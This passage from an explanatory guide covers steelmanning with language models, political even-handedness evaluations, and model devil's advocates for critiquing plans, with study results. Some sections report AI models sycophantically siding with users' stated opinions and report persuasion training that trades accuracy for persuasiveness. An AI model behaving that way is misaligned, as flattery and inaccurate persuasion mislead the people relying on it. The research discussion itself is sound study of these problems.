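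| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

The imitations came close to the genuine reasons, with the largest gaps on vaccines. The pass rates are harder to interpret than the ratings, because Brand and colleagues do not report how many genuine reasons would have passed. The standard was roughly the average genuine reason, so many genuine reasons presumably fell short too.

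The veganism results show why a test needs genuine texts for comparison. On a stricter criterion that counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' imitations passed 32% of the time. Meat-eaters were also lukewarm about their own side's reasons, so the low pass rate doesn't by itself show that the vegans failed to understand them.

Before anyone rated the texts, Brand and colleagues also put every reason in the first person and deleted the insults. One writer had called vaccine refusers "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, and the raters saw only the part about becoming magnetic. The results therefore measure whether people know their opponents' reasons, but not whether they can state those reasons without insults.

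Writers who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral. But people who spent more time reading about the topic, or discussing it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

The researchers deliberately asked for something an opponent might say rather than the best reason they could give. Familiar reasons are enough to pass such a test. Because post-training favours typical answers, a language model should do well on it but could still miss the best argument.

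Whole statements can fool people too. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with half of them pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, with a bonus for correct guesses. They did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party.

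However, a statistical model using the same texts was right about 70% of the time, so the real and fake statements did differ in ways the readers had missed. One commenter objected that the task was too easy, because anybody can write "I am a Republican", and said that judges need to ask questions, as they would for an hour in Caplan's design.

### Whether a steelman invents a view that nobody holds

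A steelman can go wrong by replacing a view with a different one. A reader commenting on Caplan's post complained about people who quietly swap an opponent's premises for their own and then mock the result. The argument about shared time off involves the same swap, though it is kindly meant. It replaces a religious duty with an economic benefit because the person asking finds economic benefits convincing. That person may then refute the argument and believe they have answered the campaigners, when no campaigner ever made it. Models are probably prone to this too, since the Assistant usually writes the steelman.

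The reply is that an argument can be sound even if nobody holds it. If shared time off is worth more, that is a reason to close the shops, whatever the campaigners think. And people often welcome a better argument for what they already believe. Brand and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that you should restate an opponent's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way".

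Dennett's rule also helps the user tell whether a steelman has improved someone's case or replaced it with another. If the churchgoer says that shared time off is part of what she means by a day of rest, the steelman has improved her case. If she says the argument is fine but isn't her reason, the user has learned a new argument for Sunday closing but still hasn't heard hers. The objection is therefore right about a steelman presented as a report of what people think, but has little force against one presented simply as an argument.

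### A procedure for the recognisable case

1. State the position in its holders' own terms.
2. Gather texts that they wrote, preferably for each other.
3. Have the model draft the case from those texts.
4. Move hedges and rebuttals into a separate section.
5. Ask people who hold the view to judge the draft.
6. Revise it, and show the new version to different holders.

The wording of a request can change which side a model takes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics, with questions phrased in each side's preferred terms. The models' positions differed between phrasings by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and by 1.14 points when the questions took one side's premises for granted. Changing only the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. These figures concern the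 models' own stances, so it is an inference that the terms a position's supporters use also produce a better steelman. Still, a user who asks for the case for "restricting shop hours" is already using the critics' description. As with any role prompt, it is also best to leave out which side the user is on.

The texts should come from a single group. Churchgoers, shop workers' unions and owners of small shops may all want the same law for different reasons, and a case that blends those reasons may be one that none of the groups would make. If all three matter, the user can ask for a separate steelman for each.

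The draft may describe a view correctly and then misapply it. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested seven models for this, most of them among the leading open-weight models of December 2024. They invented a world of thinking geometric shapes in which no shape chooses how many angles it has, but shapes with fewer angles can more easily join the Highest Council. They asked the models what would make this world just according to John Rawls, who held that inequalities must benefit the worst-off, and according to Robert Nozick, who held that any distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their holdings fairly.

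The best model, QwQ-32B-preview, suggested that Rawls might accept a council of triangles and squares if its decisions improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. Qwen2.5-7B attributed Rawls's principle to Nozick, and Llama 3.3 70B had Nozick call for non-discrimination, which isn't part of his theory. Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled Rawls correctly but made proposals any egalitarian might have made. The models did worse on Nozick overall, perhaps because people write about him less. This was a small test of models now two years old, and the researchers graded the answers themselves. But a user can easily borrow their method by asking what the position implies for a case the texts don't mention, such as whether online shops should deliver on Sundays, and checking whether the answer follows from the campaigners' reasons or only from general goodwill towards shop workers.

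Giving the model a role at this stage can lead it to caricature. If the prompt says "You are a devout churchgoer", the model may add scripture and indignation that the texts don't contain. Describing the readers is probably safer. For example, the prompt could ask for an article for the campaign's own newsletter, whose readers already agree, so the article doesn't need to reassure sceptics.

A role is more useful once a draft exists. The user can ask the model to read the draft as a long-standing campaigner and note anything such a person would never say, would put differently or would find missing. The model's comments may be stereotyped too, but they are quick to get, and the user can check each one against the texts before taking up a real campaigner's time.

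Hedges and rebuttals belong in the separate section because the user will need them later to judge whether the case is right. Moving them also shows how substantial the case is. If only three sentences are left, the model probably had little material to work from, and the count of shared claims in the previous section can confirm this.

**The judges** have to be people who hold the view, because an outsider who expects a weak case may mistake the real one for a fake. In another comment on Caplan's post, David Friedman recalls defending the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater to a friendly stranger at Harvard in 1964. The stranger had no answer to Friedman's arguments, had clearly never heard them before, and finally asked whether he was joking. Besides asking the judges to guess who wrote the text, the user can ask them what they would cut and what is missing, then use their answers to revise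 it.

Writing a rough steelman by hand before asking the model for one may be worthwhile. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite one. Arguing the opposite side reduced their animosity and shifted their own position. Someone who leaves all the writing to a model may miss these effects, though the shift in position could as easily be towards a mistake.

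### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic has made passing the ideological Turing test an explicit aim for Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) states that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in ways "that side would recognize and support". The evaluation published with it used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair contained similar requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for a persuasive essay supporting each party's healthcare policy.

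Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. Even-handedness means that both requests received equally deep, engaged and well-supported answers. Opposing perspectives means that a response acknowledged the other side, for example with a "however". Refusals are responses that declined the task. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the documentation for the test, states that a grader's estimate counts as a yes if it exceeds 0.5 and as a no otherwise. A score of 95% therefore means that 95% of pairs passed, though some may have been only roughly balanced.

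| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The comparison between companies is not quite fair. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. It also used one of its own models, Sonnet, to grade its models, though GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. OpenAI has its own test, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the company had reported a month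 earlier that GPT-5 was less biased than its previous models.

Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In May, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reported that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. In June, Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as similar to earlier models on bias and integrity.

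These scores are weak evidence of whether Claude would pass an ideological Turing test, because the method compares two responses and nobody who holds either view reads them. A model that wrote a shallow stereotype of a Democrat and an equally shallow one of a Republican could get full marks. The graders sometimes disagreed even about balance. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that Claude failed but GPT-5 accepted, although one response had only remarked that the issue was complex.

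Some of Anthropic's other aims conflict with writing a recognisable case. Claude should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, but a movement's own terms are often loaded. A "however" that helps a voter who has asked a general question gets in the way when somebody has asked for one side's case. The change in Opus 4.8 may therefore mean that steelmanning needs more editing at the fourth step.

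### Whether a partisan role makes a case more persuasive

A case that believers recognise might also persuade them better. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested this idea on 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Most participants read three short messages, on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, then rated their support for each position on a 100-point scale. GPT-4 wrote some messages with the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, and others without a role. Eight political consultants wrote the rest.

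Giving GPT-4 a partisan role made no clear difference to how far its messages moved readers. When the role matched the reader's party, messages in favour of a position moved readers 1.23 points further than messages without a role, and messages against a position moved them 1.28 points less. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time.

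Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misunderstood what partisans believe, or reduced each party to its most common view. Another possible explanation is their prompt, which told the model not to reveal its party and to argue for the assigned position even if that party rejects it. One "Democrat" therefore had to argue that American elections are rigged, and readers could hardly be expected to recognise that as typical of a Democrat. The 46% is thus weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could present a view that Democrats do hold.

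GPT-4 without a role did better than the consultants, by 3.01 points for messages in favour and 2.35 for messages against. Its advantage was on positions associated with the right, and all eight consultants were Democrats. They may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. If so, a model would be most useful for steelmanning the positions its user disagrees with most. But the messages date from late 2023, and current models may play partisans much better than GPT-4 did.

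### Why one score is not enough

A case can be persuasive, recognisable or true without being the other two. Three arguments for Sunday closing, with invented verdicts, show how the qualities come apart:

| Argument | Persuades undecided people | Campaigners recognise it | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| God commanded a day of rest | Seldom | Yes | No survey could settle it |
| Time off is worth more when people share it | Often | Some do | Plausible |
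| Divorce doubled after shops opened on Sundays (a made-up statistic) | Often | Yes | No |

If the user keeps revising the case to make it more persuasive, it is likely to accumulate false but impressive statistics. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) summarises an experiment in which additional training made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o in several settings. Filling the conversation with information was the main way to persuade people, and accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Revising the case until campaigners recognise it as their own doesn't prevent this, because they may accept a false statistic that they already believe.

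The strength of an argument is also a poor guide to the truth when a model is the judge. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, had nine models argue for and against every possible answer to a question and then choose the answer with the strongest argument. Across nine tasks, this beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in only 47 of 81 comparisons. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 80% to 75%. The researchers suggest that a capable model may choose a wrong answer because it has built a good case for it.

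Each quality therefore needs its own judges. Undecided readers can report whether the case moved them, and people who hold the view can report whether the case represents it. Somebody also has to check the claims against sources to see whether they are true. Averaging the three scores would hide the made-up divorce statistic, because it scores well on the other two qualities.

### A worked test

Suppose the user now shows each of 200 campaigners for Sunday closing a different pair of texts, one by a real campaigner and one by the model, and asks which is the model's. They are right 112 times, or 56%. If they were guessing, they would be right about 100 times.

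The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 63%. Since this includes 50%, the result doesn't establish that campaigners can tell the model's texts from real ones. Guessing alone would produce a score at least this far from 100 correct out of 200, in either direction, about one time in ten.

The result doesn't establish that campaigners can't spot the model's text, either. Suppose that they spot it in some share of pairs and guess in the rest. That share is twice the success rate minus one, which is 12% at the observed rate and about 26% at the top of the interval. So the result is compatible with pure guessing, and also with campaigners spotting the model's text in about a quarter of pairs. If the true success rate is 56%, the user would need about 540 judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing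 it from guessing. To claim a pass, the user should choose a limit in advance, such as 60%, and require the whole interval to fall below it. This result would fail at that limit because its interval extends to about 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent. They won't be if 20 campaigners judge ten pairs each, because some campaigners will be consistently better at it than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the 200 judgements provide about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to 46.5% to 65.5%. Showing everybody the same pair would be worse, because the result would apply to only one text by the model.

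A success rate well below 50% would also be a warning, because it would mean that campaigners mistake the model's texts for the real ones more often than not. Perhaps the model's texts include everything people expect of a campaigner but lack a real person's oddities.

Campaigners might also recognize the model's text by its style rather than by how well it represents their views. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, even people who had read only messages by humans named an AI as the likely author 25% of the time. To reduce this problem, the user can have the same model rewrite both texts in a plain style and check that each keeps all its reasons. The user can then ask the campaigners which text came from somebody who believes it.

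## Red-teaming a plan or an argument with assigned critics

Organisations assigned people to argue against their own plans long before language models existed. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the devil's advocate, whose job was to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who recounts this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), ran two experiments and found that assigned critics did much less good than people who really disagreed.

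### Assigned critics and real dissenters

In the first experiment, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much to award the victim in a personal injury case. They all favoured a low sum, and the experimenters had secretly scripted every message they received. One member of each group argued for a high award, using the same arguments each time. In some groups this member appeared to believe in the high award, and in others the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, people who had faced the dissenter who seemed sincere listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the low award.

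Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate would work as well as a real dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. The accomplice was either a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to reject the assigned position, and one known to hold it. Everyone then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The advocate known to hold the assigned position typed the same words as the real dissenter and differed only in having been asked to argue, yet she did no better than the other two advocates.

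An assigned critic can still help where real disagreement exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep backing a losing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups disagreed at the outset, and some had a devil's advocate. This tendency fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier for people to voice doubts they already had.

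Nemeth suggests several reasons why role-played dissent fails. A role-player shows no conviction, a real dissenter persists even when it hurts them, and listeners treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade a role-player to change position. The 2001 study helps to choose between these reasons, because its script kept persistence constant and one of the advocates believed the position they argued. The best explanation left for the difference between role-played and real dissent is that listeners discount what a role-player says.

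People will probably discount a model's objections at least as much as those of a human devil's advocate, since everyone knows that somebody has told it to object. Its objections also come with the role, so sincerity can't make them more persuasive. It is less clear whether a model would persist in its objections more than a person would. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research showing that human devil's advocates risk their acceptance in the group, a risk that doesn't apply to a model. But models drift out of their roles in long conversations and often back down when challenged.

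All of this concerns whether a critic makes other people think. Who the critic is matters much less when the task is to find faults. If a critic points out that a festival plans to sell 8,600 tickets for 8,000 places, the organisers can check the numbers whether or not the critic is sincere.

For the first job, Nemeth recommends an exercise that comes close to real dissent without needing a dissenter. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she described an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. The benefit is supposed to come from writing the memo, so a firm that had a model write it would probably lose most of that benefit.

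### Model critics in decisions with a right answer

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiment with a model as devil's advocate. In 120 groups, mostly of three, 350 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate and often mistaken AI system called RiskComp. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a critic. It challenged either the group's majority opinion or RiskComp's advice, and either posted three short questions at the start or replied throughout. The version that replied throughout objected only when someone's reasoning supported the view it was assigned to challenge.

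Of the four critics tested, only the one that challenged RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. It was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with four critics tested, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in six. The critics that challenged the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, made no clear difference.

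The groups with the successful critic also wrote the most, about 200 more words than groups without one, but they rated their own performance the lowest of any condition. People's impressions are therefore a poor measure of whether a critic helped. Participants sometimes stopped listening to the critic altogether. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own", after a critic kept repeating itself.

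*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. In the study, 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so a group could reliably identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when people agreed too quickly. It did not know the facts about the candidates. The share of groups that chose correctly was 56.5% with GPT-5, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, compared with 32.6% without it.

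Devil's advocacy was only one of the three interventions, so its share of the gain is unknown. Some of the gain may have come from winning over a last undecided member, since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent about 60% more messages of agreement, which one would not expect if the main effect had been dissent.

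More discussion doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got them to share more information but had no significant effect on their choice. The model was older than in the hiring experiment, and the interventions were different. The hiring task may also have been easier because group members started out leaning towards different candidates. If so, the hiring groups resembled those in which Greitemeyer and colleagues found that an advocate helped.

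### Model critics in decisions without one

Many decisions have no known correct answer, so researchers studying them can measure only the discussion and how people felt about it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for groups in which junior members are afraid to disagree. A junior member sends an objection privately to a model, which rewords it and posts it as its own. The paper presents the design and its rationale but no experiment.

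The same research group tested the idea the following year in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group had two tasks, choosing a team leader and choosing a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards safe options and the junior towards bold ones, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group did one task without a model. For the other, half the groups had a model that posted its own counterarguments, and half had one that also passed on the junior's private messages.

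| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No model | Model's own counterarguments | Junior's messages relayed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

The counterarguments made juniors happier with the process, partly because they were no longer alone in disagreeing. Having the model relay juniors' messages had the opposite of its intended effect. Juniors watched the group pass over their ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This resembles the case of Nemeth's sincere advocate, whose real opinion lost its effect once it looked like an assignment. Each version of the model had only 12 juniors, so the averages are rough. Across all conditions, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

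A model's objections can have more effect on somebody working alone. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students improve a city website where residents report potholes and other problems. After a first draft, a third of the students reflected on their own work, a third read guidance on how different users' interests might conflict, and the rest received eight objections from a deliberately antagonistic GPT-4.1 agent, each on behalf of somebody the design would affect. One objection was that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, and a student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed callers to the city's call centre.

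Students who reflected alone edited 0.53 ideas on average, compared with 1.60 for those with the guidance and 1.93 for those with the agent. The last two figures don't differ significantly. Han and Martelaro had adapted the guidance from the agent's own instructions, so the questions evidently produced much of the benefit even without an antagonist to ask them. But the agent raised concerns that neither of the other groups thought of.

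None of this shows that the designs got better. The students' ratings of their designs did not differ significantly between the groups, and no outside judges assessed the designs. Some students felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas. Han and Martelaro warn against this confidence, since no older resident had looked at the chatbot.

### Making a model more sceptical from the inside

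A model critic may also agree too readily with the person it is supposed to criticise. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this by separately adding three role vectors from Lu and colleagues' persona map (the skeptic, the devil's advocate and the judge) to the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The models then answered philosophical questions after a user had stated an opinion. Without an added vector, Gemma chose the user's side 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

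For comparison, Kelkar and colleagues built a vector to reduce agreement, using about 2,000 pairs of agreeing and honest answers. They measured the log odds of the answer that agreed with the user. On average, the three role vectors lowered these log odds 68% as much as the specialised vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. This is a good result for vectors not made for this purpose, and it suggests that a sceptical role includes some real reluctance to agree.

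But lower odds of agreement do not always mean a different answer. In Qwen, the judge vector reduced the log odds by 86% as much as the specialised vector did, but it reduced the share of agreeing answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the specialised vector. Sometimes only the phrasing changed. When a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke and argued that all knowledge comes from experience, the unaltered Gemma's reply was flattering and agreed with him. With the skeptic vector, the reply included "I must respectfully disagree with your complete dismissal of innate knowledge." But when the model had to choose between the two answers, its choice was the same as before.

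The sceptical phrase also appeared in answers to factual questions. When told that water is a chemical element, Qwen with the skeptic vector "respectfully" disagreed and gave the right answer, which it had also given without the vector. The skeptic and judge versions were correct on all 16 true and false claims, so steering had not made them contradict everything. The devil's advocate version gave a clearly correct answer to 13.

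The method is also less precise than the role names suggest. In Qwen, random pushes of the same size also reduced agreement, though by widely varying amounts, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Gemma agreed less when pushed towards the "contrarian" role, whereas Qwen agreed less when pushed away from it. Only someone who can alter a model's activations can use the method, and a critic who agrees less has not necessarily found a flaw.

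### Setting up the critics

A user can set up critics with an ordinary prompt, as in this invented example. A music festival with 8,000 places sells tickets online, with a limit of four per payment card. The organisers want to know how ticket touts, who buy tickets to resell at a profit, might get round the rules.

The prompt should specify the adversary's goal and knowledge. "You are a ruthless tout" may produce only rudeness, as happened when models played villains badly. A better prompt would be "You want to buy 100 tickets and resell them. You have 30 payment cards and have read the published rules, but you know nobody on the staff." This gives the model a specific problem to solve and lets the organisers rule out any attack that depends on inside information. A fire inspector or a neighbour who wants the music to stop at eleven would need a different goal and different documents.

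The prompt should not say who wrote the plan. Qwen's 84% shows how strongly a stated opinion can influence an answer, and a user who writes "here is my plan" has stated one. Attributing the plan to a hated rival is no more neutral and may only make the objections harsher.

The prompt should also ask for **the evidence that would confirm each fault**. This makes vague objections easy to spot:

| Objection | What would confirm it | Verdict |
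|---|---|---|
| One buyer can use several cards | Buy with two cards and one address | Real |
| Touts can return unsold tickets for a full refund | Compare the refund deadline with the festival date | Real |
| Staff could leak the discount codes | Find the codes in the plan | False, as there are none |
| The website might crash | Run a load test | Unsettled |

**A critic with no role** should receive the same plan and the same request, without the tout persona. Faults that both critics find can't be credited to the role. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the request often matters more than the role. The researchers inserted errors into 30 recent scientific papers and asked models to review them, using either one sentence telling the model to write as if it were a journal referee or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. On the astrophysics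 papers, the longer prompt raised the share of errors caught from 11.9% to 37.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.7% to 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, at 60.5% and 61.3%.

The same benchmark included OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 real reviews from machine-learning conferences. It caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers. Its size may explain much of this, but a critic can evidently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

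Finally, a person has to sort the objections, preferably from a shuffled list that doesn't show which critic wrote what. An organiser who checks an objection and comes to believe it can raise it at the next meeting as their own view. The group then hears from somebody who really disagrees, which was the only kind of critic that worked in Nemeth's experiments.

### Planting faults to test a critic

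The organisers can't tell from a list of objections how many faults the critic missed, but they can get some idea by planting faults in a copy of the plan and counting how many the critic catches. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method on a tool for checking AI papers. It defines recall as the share of all actual faults that the critic finds, and precision as the share of the critic's objections that are actual faults. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to estimate recall. They couldn't estimate precision this way, so they checked 316 of the tool's objections by hand.

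A planted fault should contradict something else in the document or leave a gap that a careful reader would notice. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of contradictions, such as changing a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in a paper's abstract but not in its results. In the festival plan, a colleague could raise the number of tickets to 8,600 in one paragraph and delete the sentence about who can cancel the event in a storm.

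Suppose the colleague plants 10 faults and the critic makes 20 objections. Six identify planted faults, three identify real faults that nobody had planted, and 11 are wrong. Then

recall of planted faults = 6 / 10 = 60%

precision = (6 + 3) / 20 = 45%

Counting only the planted faults would put precision at 30% and penalise the critic for its three most useful objections. The recall figure is rough because, with only ten faults, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so a second critic that found eight would not be clearly better.

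Recall can also be used to estimate how many faults remain. If the critic finds 60% of natural faults too, then the three it found suggest that the plan had about five, with two still there. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, considers a similar correction for research papers and points out that it fails for any kind of fault the critics never find, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to make them subtler, partly by deleting text.

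Precision is easy to neglect. In Litvak's test the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 planted errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false positives by having the reviewers read clean copies, and found rates below 10% for most systems, but they counted only clear claims of error, such as that a sum was wrong. A business plan attracts many more objections that are matters of judgement, so the festival's critic could easily do worse.

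### How much five critics add

If one critic finds 60% of the planted faults, it seems natural to run five. Each misses a given fault with probability 0.4. If their misses are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so together they should find

10 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 9.9 faults.

Now suppose that three of the ten faults are invisible to all five critics, and that each critic finds six of the other seven. Each critic still has a recall of 60% when tested alone, but all five together can't find more than seven faults.

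| Number of critics | Faults found if misses are independent | Faults found if three are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.0 |

The second critic should find two or three new faults if the critics' misses are independent, and about one if they share blind spots. With only ten faults, the count is weak evidence of which case applies, so it helps to add up the results over several plans.

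Litvak's results lie between the two cases. Each of the 11 systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors, and together they caught 93, so using different systems helped a great deal. But if their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they should have caught all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

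Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Five roles on one model are probably closer to three runs of one model than to 11 different systems, since personas on a single model tend to give similar answers. Litvak did not test this, and roles with different goals should at least examine different parts of a plan. Developers use personas to widen safety tests of AI models for a similar reason. Still, if five critics on one model all find no fault with part of a plan, that is only weak evidence that the part is sound.

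The organisers will probably gain more from two or three different models than from five characters played by one model. They can also give each critic something different to read, such as the ticketing contract, last year's complaints or the site map, so that the critics have different information as well as different ways of talking. To check separately for missing information, the organisers can list what any festival plan should contain before looking at this one, then have the model find each item in the text. An entry for "who can cancel the event in a storm" would show that the sentence the colleague deleted is missing.
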